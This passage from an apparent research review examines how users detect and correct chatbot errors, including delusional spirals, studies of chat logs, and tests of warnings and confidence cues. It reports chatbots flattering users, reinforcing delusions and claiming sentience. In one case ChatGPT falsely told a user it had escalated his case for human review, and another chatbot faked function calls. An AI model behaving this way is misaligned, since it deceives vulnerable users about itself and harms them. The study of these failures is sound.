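A user should therefore let the chatbot work through the problem again rather than accept a quick yes or no. But they can't tell from an average gain which answer to believe. In Lee's longer test, about 147 answers in 1,000 changed from wrong to right and 90 from right to wrong, so at most 62% of the changed answers were right.

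The result may also depend on having the right answer among the options. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested small models on short factual questions without options. The study separated what the user does in a follow-up message, such as asking again or objecting, from any answer the message contains. One model kept 81 wrong answers when asked the same questions a second time. Asking several more times corrected two of them, and starting a fresh chat corrected none. Telling the model the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording.

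Models also tended to adopt a plausible wrong answer when the user suggested one, so a model's acceptance of a correction does not show that the user was right. On this kind of question, users could fix the error mainly when they already knew the answer. Several people in Sharma and colleagues' interviews relied on restarting, which clears a muddled conversation but does not fix an error that the model makes every time.

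Supplying a single retrieved sentence that contained the answer repaired 67% to 76% of persistent errors, compared with at most 16% for a sentence that did not. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), two open models had complete evidence, but their accuracy still fell by 32.9 and 12.6 percentage points after a message in which the user insisted on an answer.

### Apologies

Users may also take an apology as a sign that the chatbot has changed its answer. In Alnasser and colleagues' experiment, 33% of replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those kept the original claim. By these figures, apologies appeared in about 39% of the replies that changed the claim and 30% of those that kept it, so an apology is weak evidence of a change. Apologies were also more common after strong challenges (42%) than after mild ones (23%). An AI model labelled the replies. Its labels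 often differed from a human expert's on how far a claim had changed, but much less on whether the chatbot had apologised or had broadly kept its claim.

One participant in Sharma and colleagues' study had encountered the same thing in practice, with a chatbot that "apologized but repeats the same answer". Such a reply can satisfy a user who doesn't compare the two answers.

Apologies may also keep people coming back. In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,536 messages donated by 36 undergraduates. An apology from ChatGPT was the strongest predictor that a student would use it more the following week. Revising prompts, expressing frustration and asking for clarification predicted that a student would stop. Replies in which ChatGPT stated a limitation and declined the task hurt continued use at least as much as outright errors did. These are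 correlations in a small group, and the students who got apologies may have been those who bothered to object. But if the pattern is general, a company that tracks how often people return has a reason to prefer apologies to plain statements of a limit, even though such statements are far more useful to someone who misreads the chatbot.

Challenges to advice sometimes had a more useful result. The models in Alnasser and colleagues' experiment deferred to an outside authority in 57% of replies about health advice and 49% of replies about legal advice, often by recommending a doctor or lawyer. A user who follows that recommendation gets an independent check on the advice.

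### Asking why it went wrong

A user who has noticed an error still has to find its cause, and the obvious way is to ask the chatbot. People also ask whether it is misleading them, as Allan Brooks did repeatedly during a delusional spiral with ChatGPT in 2025. A person can often remember what they were thinking when they made a mistake, but a chatbot composes its explanation like any other reply, so the explanation can be plausible without describing what caused the error.

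One WildChat user asked a chatbot how many adjustable values a neural network had, and it answered 7,155,072. The user then ran a counting program that the chatbot had supplied, which gave 6,565,536. When the user asked about the difference, the chatbot replied that "Manual calculations are prone to human error". No human had calculated anything, though the reply sounds like an admission. A user who accepted it might conclude that the chatbot had been careless once, and miss the more useful lesson that it could not run programs and had produced the figure as text.

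Persistent questioning sometimes gets closer to the truth. Another user, playing a chess-like game, asked the chatbot to call a random function to choose the moves, and it reported results as if it had. When the user asked whether it had really called anything or had "just made them up", it replied that the numbers were "purely hypothetical examples". The user already knew that random numbers have to come from some real program, so they could ask a question that was hard to answer vaguely.

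Researchers have measured reversals much more often than the accuracy of such explanations, so it is unclear how far users can rely on the explanations. Some related work is discouraging. Gladys Tyen and colleagues wrote in the title of a 2024 paper that language models "cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location". Newer models reason better, though, and Lee's results show that even small ones can correct some mistakes without help. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) describes models' disclosure of their failures as unstable under reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards some replies over others. A user who finds that one version discloses its mistakes therefore can't assume that the next version will.

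### Corrections that do not last

A correction may disappear later even if the chatbot understood and applied it. Ten of the 16 people Sharma and colleagues interviewed said that chatbots lost track of the context, which was the most common complaint. One said that users might "spend hours telling it the right context or start a new chat". Some of the programmers in Sato's collection also reported that an element they had corrected reverted after an unrelated request.

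Experiments confirm that long exchanges cause problems, but they have not yet shown that chatbots often stop following corrections they have accepted. Sato cites simulations by Laban and colleagues (2025) in which models' performance on six kinds of task fell by an average of 39% when the instructions were spread over several messages. The models made an early guess and then had difficulty revising it. A user's correction is also a late instruction, but the simulations did not test corrections specifically.

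Sato's own, more direct test gave two current models a requirement in the first message and an unrelated request in the second, then checked whether the result still met the requirement. The result met it in all 15 trials that could be judged, and in all 8 trials of a second set in which the request was to restructure the work. But 23 successes in a row are compatible with the models dropping the requirement in up to about 12% of trials. The conversations also lasted only a few messages, while the people who complained had usually worked for much longer and on larger projects.

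A user who assumes that the chatbot will keep following a correction it has accepted will stop checking for the error and can easily miss its return. It is safer to repeat important requirements and recheck earlier corrections after each large change. A new conversation may also start without these requirements and corrections. When one WildChat user asked for an instruction from an earlier session, the chatbot said that it retained nothing between sessions and that the user would have to provide the instruction again. Many products now have some form of memory, but Sato examined twelve mechanisms for keeping instructions and found none documented to meet all four requirements proposed for a reliable record of accepted corrections.

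### Where repair works

Correcting a chatbot by talking to it works best when something outside the conversation shows whether the correction succeeded. The user with the neural network could tell that one of the figures was wrong without the chatbot's explanation, because the program had produced a different number. When code crashes, the user can also paste the error message into the chat, which gives the chatbot more information than "it doesn't work".

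Sato found a similar pattern in the programmers' accounts. In four comparisons, chatbots followed a correction immediately when it stated a condition anyone could check, such as a request for a fix together with a test, or an earlier version of a file that still worked, but not when it reported that something was broken. The accounts Sato used to classify the corrections also included their outcomes, which could have influenced the classification. In one case, the chatbot followed a checkable correction but later dropped it.

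Obvious failures help in the same way. One WildChat user wanted a picture of a pendulum, but the chatbot kept supplying image links that did not display. After several attempts, the user asked instead for a short program to draw the pendulum, which the chatbot could write. Other users pasted in the text of a web page after learning that the chatbot could not open it. In both cases, users changed the request to fit what the chatbot could do.

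Running the code can still leave one misreading in place after correcting another. A user asked the chatbot to rewrite a program for the new version of a software library, and the result kept failing. The user eventually worked out that the version was outdated and sent a link to the library's official documentation for the chatbot to use "as reference", but the chatbot could not open it.

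## Long conversations that went wrong and how people left them

Delusional spirals are the hardest test of whether people can use the ways they have to correct a mistake about a chatbot. A user in a spiral can spend weeks or months on a false belief, lose sleep and money over it, and act on it outside the chat, whereas sending a chatbot a link it cannot open wastes only a little time. Throughout the spiral, the user can still ask the chatbot, check elsewhere, start a new conversation or close the window.

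### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, had asked ChatGPT everyday questions for a couple of years, such as whether his dog would survive eating shepherd's pie. In May 2025 he asked it about the number pi. The conversation moved on to the nature of mathematics and reality, and ChatGPT told him he was creating a new framework for understanding the world, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), an NPR story.

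Early on, Brooks told ChatGPT that he hadn't graduated from high school and asked how he could be making mathematical discoveries. It answered that this was probably an advantage, because it gave him a unique perspective. Brooks had noticed that something didn't fit, but the reply turned his objection into support, and he got no further. The reply was worthless as evidence, because ChatGPT could also have counted it in his favour if he had been a professor of mathematics.

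Brooks came to believe that the new mathematics could break encryption, that he had found a message from aliens, and that his work had made ChatGPT sentient. With his permission, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later read the transcripts, which run to more than a million words. Adler (2025) recounts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that ChatGPT told Brooks the fate of the world was in his hands, encouraged him to build a tractor beam, and urged him to report security flaws to the US National Security Agency.

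Brooks contacted authorities in the United States and Canada to warn them, which also put ChatGPT's claims to people outside the conversation. Nobody responded, and he became less certain. But the silence didn't show that the claims were false, because an agency might also ignore a genuine warning. According to CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, ChatGPT gave him a more exciting explanation, that the agencies had him under surveillance. He had again noticed a problem, but he still couldn't tell whether the fault lay with the agencies, his messages or the mathematics.

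Brooks found the error by taking the claims to Gemini, Google's chatbot. Gemini eventually told him that they were impossible, which suggests that he had to press for a clear answer. Like the newcomers who corrected control-room crews in simulated emergencies, Gemini had no part in the original assessment. Brooks then confronted ChatGPT, which acknowledged that none of the claims were real. Chatbots also retract true statements, so this admission would have been weak evidence without Gemini's answer.

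Brooks had now corrected his main false belief, but he still misread ChatGPT in another way. He wrote that the episode needed to go to OpenAI immediately, and ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation for internal review. When he asked whether that was true, ChatGPT said his distress had automatically set off a critical alert and that it had also raised one manually. A few hours later he asked for an update, and it said the conversation was marked for human review.

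ChatGPT could not start a human review or see whether any automatic system had raised an alert, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler by email. Brooks knew by then that ChatGPT had misled him for weeks, and he questioned its promise. This failed because he was asking ChatGPT to verify its own claim about itself. Other people have made the same mistake about what ChatGPT can do. Adler mentions a distressed user who believed that it was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

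Brooks finally reported the problem to OpenAI's support team. After an automated exchange, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him and the memories it had stored. When he objected that he was reporting serious psychological harm, support replied that chatbots make mistakes and suggested that he give bad answers a thumbs-down. He tried a third time, also without success.

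### What the chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* covers 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 users who had experienced a delusional spiral. Where the researchers could identify the model, most messages came from chats with GPT-4o, which ChatGPT used for much of 2024 and 2025. The researchers read the logs and created 28 labels for what users and chatbots did, such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient". A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then scored every message on the labels that applied to it.

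To test the labels, the researchers compared 560 of the model's decisions with those of three human readers. The model agreed with the majority in 77.9% of cases, with a kappa of 0.57. Most of its errors were labels it should not have applied. The human majority rejected 116 of the 299 labels it applied in this test, so many of the study's percentages are probably too high.

According to the latest summary of *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, more than 70% of chatbot messages showed signs of sycophancy. This broad category includes restating what the user has just said, which chatbots did in 36.3% of their messages and which is often harmless. Chatbots gave grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, but human readers who checked 13 messages with this label confirmed only 4. Chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient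 in 21.2% of their messages, and this figure is firmer because the readers confirmed 13 of the 14 they checked.

The researchers also asked whether some kinds of message came before longer conversations. For each label, they fitted this equation:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × label + β₂ × share of conversation completed + error

Here "label" is 1 if the message carries the label and 0 otherwise, and e^β₁ is the expected remaining length with the label divided by that without it. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was also longer, apparently by at least half.

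These ratios show that declarations of love and claims of sentience turn up in long conversations, but not that such messages kept people talking. Once the equation accounts for the share of a conversation completed, the remaining length depends almost entirely on the total length. Halfway through a conversation of 20 messages, 10 remain, and halfway through one of 2,000, 1,000 remain. The researchers allow that such messages may prolong conversations, or that people may have to talk to a chatbot for a long time before such things come up.

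User and chatbot also tended to make these statements close together. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience, as it was on average across the whole collection. Part of the difference comes from comparing romantic conversations with all the others.

There is less evidence on how chatbots responded to counter-evidence. In one log, a user who believed that the chatbot was sentient showed it contrary articles and told it the contrary views of people they knew. The chatbot dismissed these and convinced the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. A user who believes this can interpret every further objection as an attempt to suppress the discovery.

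Jared Moore, who led the study, said in Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) that chatbots often reframe delusional thoughts positively and dismiss evidence against them. But the model applied the label for dismissing counter-evidence to only 2.7% of all chatbot messages, and the test sample contained no example that a majority of human readers accepted. The study also does not report how often chatbots dismissed counter-evidence when users offered it, which one would need to know to judge how chatbots treat it.

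Some users noticed contradictions. One complained that the chatbot sometimes claimed to have access to certain material and sometimes denied it, and wrote, "I don't know what to believe with you anymore." Another accepted that the chatbot was "just an AI" and might have lied, but supposed that it hadn't known it was lying and decided that a true friend would not leave after one fight.

Other users ran checks that the chatbot could hardly fail. One invented a ritual greeting to confirm that they were still talking to the same being. Another asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then repeatedly pasted it into new conversations. Starting a new chat is one of the easiest ways to escape a conversation that has gone wrong, but this user brought the old conversation into each new one by pasting the message.

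### What people said afterwards

*Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports on 60- to 90-minute interviews with nine people from an online community for those who had been through a delusional spiral. Many had started with practical tasks and later turned to the chatbot for emotional support, role play or collaboration on sweeping theories. According to the researchers' summary, *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026), the chatbot's strong validation sometimes led people to see it as an "intellectual authority".

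Several participants said they had come to see the chatbot as sentient or alive. Brooks went through the same change after two years of ordinary use. These users' mental models of the chatbot had been good enough for questions about dogs and diets, but despite the users' experience, the models became less accurate as the conversations got longer.

Participants also described rejecting the concerns of people around them, including their families. They called the end of the spiral "the break". One said, "I was just wrong," and one took up activities unrelated to technology. Participants did not always stop using chatbots after the break. One said they were too productive with them to stop, and another had tried to get the chatbot to help analyse the spiral. Someone who does that no longer believes the chatbot's theories but still trusts it to explain why it produced them.

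### How people got out

James, who lives in upstate New York and gave Michigan Public only his middle name, believed that ChatGPT was alive. He spent $900 on a computer to free it from OpenAI and tried to hide the plan from the company. His friends knew he was excited about an AI project, but not how far it had gone. In the summer of 2025 he read a New York Times article about Brooks and recognised his own story within a few paragraphs.

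James believed that he had a unique relationship with a unique being. The article described a stranger in Toronto whom ChatGPT had drawn into a similar mission, which made it likelier that James's experience came from how ChatGPT answers people. An argument about machine consciousness might not have shown him this cause, and recognizing the cause is the hardest step for users who are still in the conversation.

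Chad Nicholls, a man in Ohio with a background in coding, also recognised himself in Brooks, after seeing a television report. ChatGPT had told Nicholls that he had discovered a new way of training AI, and he spent six months trying to build a therapeutic chatbot based on the idea. He told CBS News that the product failed whenever he tested it. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT assured him that it was.

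Nicholls could notice trouble more easily than most users in a spiral, because his software either worked or didn't. But he could not find the cause. He asked himself, "Why would the AI lie to me?" A language model can give a false answer without a motive, and someone who looks for a motive and finds none may conclude that the answer is true.

Micky Small, a writer in Los Angeles, came out of her spiral after a prediction by ChatGPT failed. It had told her that she would meet her soulmate, a woman named Aven, on a beach in April 2025. When Small asked whether it was sure, it said it was "absolutely sure". Nobody came. About a month later, at ChatGPT's suggestion, she went to meet Aven at a bookstore an hour and a half from her home. Again nobody came, and Small says her spiral ended at that moment.

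A person failing to appear at a stated time and place is about as clear a sign as a user can get that the chatbot was wrong, but the first time was not enough to convince Small. A single missed meeting could still be a delay or a misunderstanding, and she had also hoped the story was true. She told CBS News that it was everything she had ever wanted.

In all four cases, the decisive evidence came from outside the conversation with ChatGPT. Brooks, Nicholls and Small had each questioned ChatGPT directly, and its answers had sustained their beliefs. This fits the simulations of a perfectly rational user, in which facts from elsewhere could slow or reverse a spiral. But not all four people went looking for such facts. James and Nicholls happened to see a news story. Brooks and Small found out by acting on their beliefs, which also made their spirals more harmful. Brooks phoned the authorities,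 and Small travelled to a meeting.

None of the four credits a relative with getting them out. Nicholls had withdrawn from his family. Another member of Brooks's support group, who goes by Dex, joined hoping to reach his wife after she began communicating with spirits through ChatGPT. He has given up that hope, and they are divorcing. Relatives may have little success because they dispute the belief itself, while a story like Brooks's explains how a chatbot can produce it. A simpler explanation is that someone whose husband or sister talks them out of a spiral in its first week has little reason to join a support group or speak to a reporter.

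Brooks, James and Nicholls joined the support group, the Human Line, after leaving their spirals. It has around 200 members on the chat platform Discord. Some are recovering from spirals, and others are friends or relatives of people who had one. In the group's early days, members spent much of their time reading transcripts and learning how language models work, which gave them company and a better understanding of the chatbot. James values the disagreement and the slow replies, which he never got from ChatGPT. But recovery can be partial. Dex says some people who have recently left a spiral still speak of their chatbot with reverence, which upsets the relatives in the group. The moderators tell members that the group does not replace professional therapy.

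### Who is missing from these accounts

The logs, the interviews and the news stories all draw on the same small group of people. The Human Line supplied some of the logs, and Brooks, James, Nicholls and Small are all members. The interviewers also spoke to many of the people whose logs the other team had analysed. When these sources agree, it is partly because they describe the same people.

People still in a spiral rarely volunteer for a study of spirals, so the interviews and news stories come from those who got out and explain in hindsight what changed their minds. The logs are less one-sided because relatives could also submit them, and they include those of one user who died. But the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group of people who talked to a chatbot just as long and came to no harm, so the logs can't show how a spiral differs from a long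 conversation that ends well.

Some users were probably vulnerable before they began. Brooks says he had no history of mental health problems. But in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Gemini 3 Flash labeled at least five messages from each of 15 of the 19 users as saying that they had a mental disorder or believed they had one. Some of these labels are probably wrong, since human readers confirmed only 6 of 10 in the test, and the messages don't always show whether the problem came before the spiral. Small already believed in past lives, and Nicholls's spiral grew out of conversations about childhood trauma. The chatbot may still have contributed to what followed, but these histories make it hard to say how someone else would have fared in the same conversation.

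The standard psychiatric manual defines delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change in the light of conflicting evidence. Brooks, James, Nicholls and Small changed their minds when they met such evidence, so either their beliefs were not delusions in the clinical sense or those beliefs had become less fixed by then. What worked for them may not work for someone with a psychotic illness, who needs medical care more than a better source of information.

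Nobody knows how common spirals are. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 of 800 million people. NPR could not verify the figure, which doesn't separate people who became ill through using ChatGPT from people who were already ill.

### Newer models in old conversations

Companies have since changed their models, and OpenAI has retired GPT-4o. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models would have replied differently. It used 589 stretches of conversation, most of about 20 messages, from the logs of 18 people who had been through a spiral. At each of the user's messages, the tested model received the original conversation up to that point and wrote the next reply. GPT-5.1 then judged the reply with the labels from the earlier study. "Delusional content" includes endorsing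 false beliefs and making false claims about the chatbot's abilities or sentience.

| | Delusional content | Sycophancy | Romantic or personal closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 86.2% | 62.2% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 35.5% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | about 21% | 11.1% |

The drop from the first row to the third exaggerates the progress. The researchers picked these stretches because the original replies were bad, so a second attempt would tend to look better even from the same model. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, and its rate of delusional content fell from 86.2% to 50.3% on the second attempt. Comparing GPT-4o's second attempt with GPT-5.4 is fairer and still shows a large improvement.

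Progress was uneven elsewhere. xAI's Grok 4.20 produced delusional content in about 70% of its replies when run without a reasoning stage. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 expressed closeness to the user about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (27.0% vs. 13.6%). GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo.

When Moore and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 more of the earlier conversation, each additional 100 messages raised its rate of delusional content by about 4 percentage points and its expressions of closeness by about 6. Both increases held after they controlled for how often the same behaviour had appeared in the chatbot's earlier replies. A user deep in a delusional spiral, who most needs a chatbot that disagrees, is therefore less likely to get one than a user at the start of one.

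The test doesn't show how a real user would have reacted to the new replies. If a model had contradicted Brooks in the first hour, he might have stopped there, or he might have argued until it agreed with him. The test also leaves out the memory of past conversations that many products now have. Small told CBS News that she and many others began to spiral after ChatGPT gained this feature in April 2025. OpenAI withdrew an unusually flattering update of GPT-4o in the same month, so we can't tell from the timing alone which change was responsible.

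Most such tests send messages to the model through a programming interface rather than the website that people use. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, compared the two. A language model played a user drawn to conspiracy theories, grand discoveries or signs meant for them, and research assistants pasted its messages into the ChatGPT website by hand for 20 turns. The researchers scored how much the chatbot flattered the user, escalated the story, reinforced delusions or gave harmful advice, weighting by severity. On the website, GPT-4o scored about three times as high as GPT-5. GPT-4o scored almost twice as high through the programming interface as on the website.

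GPT-5 still flattered the simulated user nearly once per turn, more often than it pushed back. It improved on GPT-4o in the timing of its suggestions to seek outside help. GPT-4o made these most often around the fourth turn and then less and less, while GPT-5 made them more often as the conversation went on. When the simulated user, still typing, claimed to be riding in an ambulance and then to have arrived at a hospital, GPT-5 responded as if this were happening.

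The audit covered only 56 conversations with two models, and the human graders agreed only moderately. Its results may also have quickly become outdated. In August 2025, GPT-5 tested through the API showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. In October, the model under the same name, given the same opening messages, showed more helpful than harmful behaviour.

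## Warnings, confidence cues and friction on the screen

Companies can change how a chatbot's replies are displayed as well as the model that generates them. ChatGPT already shows a permanent notice that it can make mistakes. Designers have also tried marking doubtful words, attaching confidence ratings and sources, and making people think before they see an answer.

### What a warning has to change

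Warnings, confidence cues and friction can make users more aware that chatbots err, lower their trust in every answer, or help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The first two effects can leave a misreading intact. A user who wrongly believes that the chatbot read the page she linked can agree that it makes mistakes and conclude that it sometimes reads pages badly. If she understood that it cannot open links, she would reject its summaries of web pages and still accept its help with grammar, so the result to look for is an improved ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

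Suppose a chatbot gives someone 100 answers, 80 of them right, and she accepts 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. The second column of the table shows what happens if a warning lowers both rates by 20 percentage points, and the third shows what happens if a feature lowers only her acceptance of wrong answers.

| | No warning | Less trust in everything | Better discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
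| Right answers accepted | 72 | 56 | 72 |
| Right answers rejected | 8 | 24 | 8 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Answers judged correctly | 78 | 66 | 82 |

With the warning, the user accepts 10 errors instead of 14, but she also rejects 16 more right answers. Researchers who counted only accepted errors would call the warning a success. The warning helps her overall only if accepting an error harms her more than four times as much as rejecting a right answer, which is plausible for drug doses and unlikely for recipes.

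*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on people who use AI to get something done. It separates scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). A person can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and miss the error. Nearly all the studies measured reliance but few measured scepticism, so when a warning lowers reliance, it is often unclear whether people noticed anything wrong.

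To test correction directly, researchers would have to find out what participants believe about the chatbot, identify those who are wrong, and give the feature to only some of them.

### Disclaimers, highlighted words and withheld answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three features in an experiment with 400 people recruited online. Each participant answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. They answered alone, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had prepared good and bad advice beforehand and assigned it at random. One group saw plain advice, and the other three saw it with one of these changes:

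- Disclaimer: a closing sentence reminded participants to verify the information, since the chatbot might not know their full situation.
- Highlighting: red marked words to which the model had given a probability below about 37%, and pink marked those below about 61%.
- Withheld answer: the advice argued for an answer without stating it, or left out the last step of the calculation.

The table shows how often people answering the LSAT questions switched to the advice when it differed from their first answer. The last column is the difference between the other two, and a larger difference means better discrimination.

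| | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Withheld answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Highlighting and withheld answers significantly reduced how often people followed bad advice. They also seem to have made people follow good advice less, although those drops were not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio between the two rates.

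With the jars, no feature significantly improved that ratio. Withholding the answer, so that people had to finish the calculation themselves, had the clearest effect. With plain advice, people moved their estimate at least slightly towards the advice in 91% of cases where it was better than their own and 85% of cases where it was not. When the answer was withheld, these figures fell to 67% and 57%. Many people apparently ignored advice that took effort to use, whether or not it would have helped, like the user in the second column of the illustration.

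The disclaimer's success on the LSAT questions is weak evidence for putting one under every reply. Bo and colleagues found one significant improvement in twelve comparisons of the ratio, across three features, two tasks and several definitions of following advice. At the usual 5% threshold, twelve comparisons would produce 0.6 false positives on average even if no feature worked. Participants also saw the disclaimer only a few times, and the researchers warn that people may learn to ignore a notice that never changes, as they do with repeated false alarms. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students responded to its diagnostic advice.

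Highlighting can also create a new misreading if users take the unmarked text as confirmed. The colours in the experiment showed how predictable each word was to the model, not whether the statement was true. A model may split probability between "large" and "big" when the fact is certain, or give a false date a high probability because its training text often repeated it. Participants saw a key that called the coloured words uncertain, but nobody told them how the system had chosen those words. Those who saw the highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than the plain-advice group did, and said it gave them less confidence.

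People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had used the advice well. On the LSAT questions, it rose more after they had wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the advice than after they had made the right choice. The disclaimer helped on one measure, since people who saw it gained less confidence from following bad advice than from following good advice.

Bo and colleagues knew which participants first answered a question wrongly, but not which ones misread GPT-4o, so their results concern mistakes in answering the questions. Participants could not ask follow-up questions, and the researchers told them not to look anything up. Half of the LSAT advice was wrong, which makes general caution look better than it would with a chatbot that is usually right.

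### Warnings about particular weaknesses

A warning can also state what a system gets wrong. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people worked with AI systems on tasks in three domains. Descriptions of where each system tended to fail helped people catch errors and rely on the system more appropriately. Such a description shows users which answers to doubt, unlike a notice that any answer may be wrong.

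A specific notice about any of the misreadings that leave traces in the WildChat logs could be very short. "This chatbot cannot open links" contradicts a user's belief that the chatbot has read a linked page, while "This chatbot can make mistakes" does not. The notice would have to come from the software's own settings and change with the product, because users would learn the wrong limit from an outdated one.

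Such notices are harder to write when the weakness is a tendency. Even in the simulations of a rational user, telling her about sycophancy reduced but did not eliminate her risk of a delusional spiral. In one experiment with people, described in the review, countermeasures that drew attention to sources made participants more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of the particular false claims they had read.

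In their review, Blanchard and colleagues call the evidence for targeted warnings promising but limited. They found no study that compared a risky subject with a safer one in the same experiment, so nobody can yet say how much users adjust their scrutiny to the subject. They list errors caught and reliance as the outcomes of Cabrera and colleagues' experiment. Neither outcome directly shows whether people gave up a mistaken idea of the system.

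### Expressed doubt and confidence ratings

The chatbot's reply can also contain the warning. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues had people answer medical questions with help from a search engine that used a language model and sometimes gave wrong answers. Some participants saw answers that expressed doubt. First-person doubt, as in the title, made people agree with the system less often and answer more accurately. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

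A user will see a sentence expressing doubt because it is in the text she is already reading. It helps her tell right answers from wrong ones only if the model expresses doubt more often when it is wrong. If the model hedges both equally, she can only trust everything less. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study that adjusted a model's explanations to match its internal confidence, which narrowed the gap between how sure users were and how often the model was right. Matching the wording to the model's confidence can help a user judge the next answer, but the study does not show whether it changes a wrong idea of where the answers come from.

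Confidence ratings show a chatbot's doubt as a label or a percentage, separate from the wording of its answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, studied how people understand these ratings. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which makes a chatbot. They first interviewed eight American chatbot users, who all wanted to know how confident the chatbot was but disagreed about what the rating meant. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already verified its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Several people switched between meanings during a single interview.

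A person who stops checking because of a high rating has misread the rating, and therefore the chatbot. Warren and colleagues suggest explaining what each rating means and what evidence it is based on. They did not test whether this would correct people who had already interpreted the rating differently.

They then ran an experiment with 5,151 adults in the United States who used generative AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of one question and a chatbot's answer, which was either right or wrong. The question was about snake plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The wrong answers advised daily watering, multiplied force by mass to get acceleration, or gave a starting dose five times too high. Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw source icons, a confidence rating, or source icons together with a confident or doubtful sentence.

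The researchers assigned high and low confidence independently of whether the answer was right. Among people who saw some confidence cue, the average accuracy ratings on a five-point scale were:

| | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Right answers | 3.77 |
| Wrong answers | 3.62 |
| Answers marked as high confidence | 3.77 |
| Answers marked as low confidence | 3.62 |

A cue that carried no information about the answer thus affected people's ratings as much as whether the answer was right or wrong. If a low cue rating had helped by making people look harder at the answer, it would have lowered their ratings of wrong answers more than those of right ones, but the researchers detected no such difference.

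Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator they had seen no longer significantly affected their trust or overall impression. On a five-point scale, trust fell by an average of 1.42 points when the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 when it was right. The drop after a wrong answer was sharper if the indicator had shown high confidence. Dhuliawala and colleagues similarly found that confidently wrong answers caused lasting distrust. Ordinary users seldom get this feedback, so they are left with their first impression, which the indicator can influence.

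The experiment measured participants' opinions about a stranger's conversation. They made no decision based on the answer, and the researchers did not ask them beforehand how they thought chatbots worked. The experiment shows that a rating can mislead people when it doesn't match the answer's accuracy, but it cannot show how much a well-matched rating would help, because none of the ratings varied with accuracy.

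### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Unlike a rating, an explanation gives users reasons to examine, but it may not help them spot wrong answers. Kim and colleagues tested explanations in 2025 with people who answered factual questions using a language model. According to Blanchard and colleagues, explanations led people to rate the responses more highly, ask fewer follow-up questions and rely more on both right and wrong answers, so the effect resembled a general rise in trust. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

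Sources had a better effect, reducing reliance on wrong answers and supporting reliance on right ones. They make it easier for users to compare the answer with something outside the conversation. But Warren and colleagues report that in the same research, sources also made people more confident, and even people who checked them still accepted some wrong answers.

A link to a source can mislead a user who doesn't open it. One person in Warren and colleagues' interviews said that a link made it seem as if the chatbot had "actually went in and did research". The same person had followed links to websites that did not exist. Another usually clicked on sources but would probably skip them when in a hurry. Interviewees preferred to see the relevant excerpt next to the claim, so that they wouldn't have to search the whole page. The excerpt might also reveal that the source doesn't support the claim.

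Visible contradictions also reduced reliance on wrong answers in the 2025 experiment. The Reddit users who caught ChatGPT reversing its position used the same clue. A designer could expose more contradictions by having the model answer a question several times and showing where the answers differ. Agreement between the answers would be much less informative, because a model can repeat its errors.

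Warnings, confidence cues and friction can help people notice a bad answer, but they don't necessarily help them find its cause. The published summaries of Kim and colleagues' results describe participants' reliance on answers, but not what participants came to believe about the system.

### Making people think first

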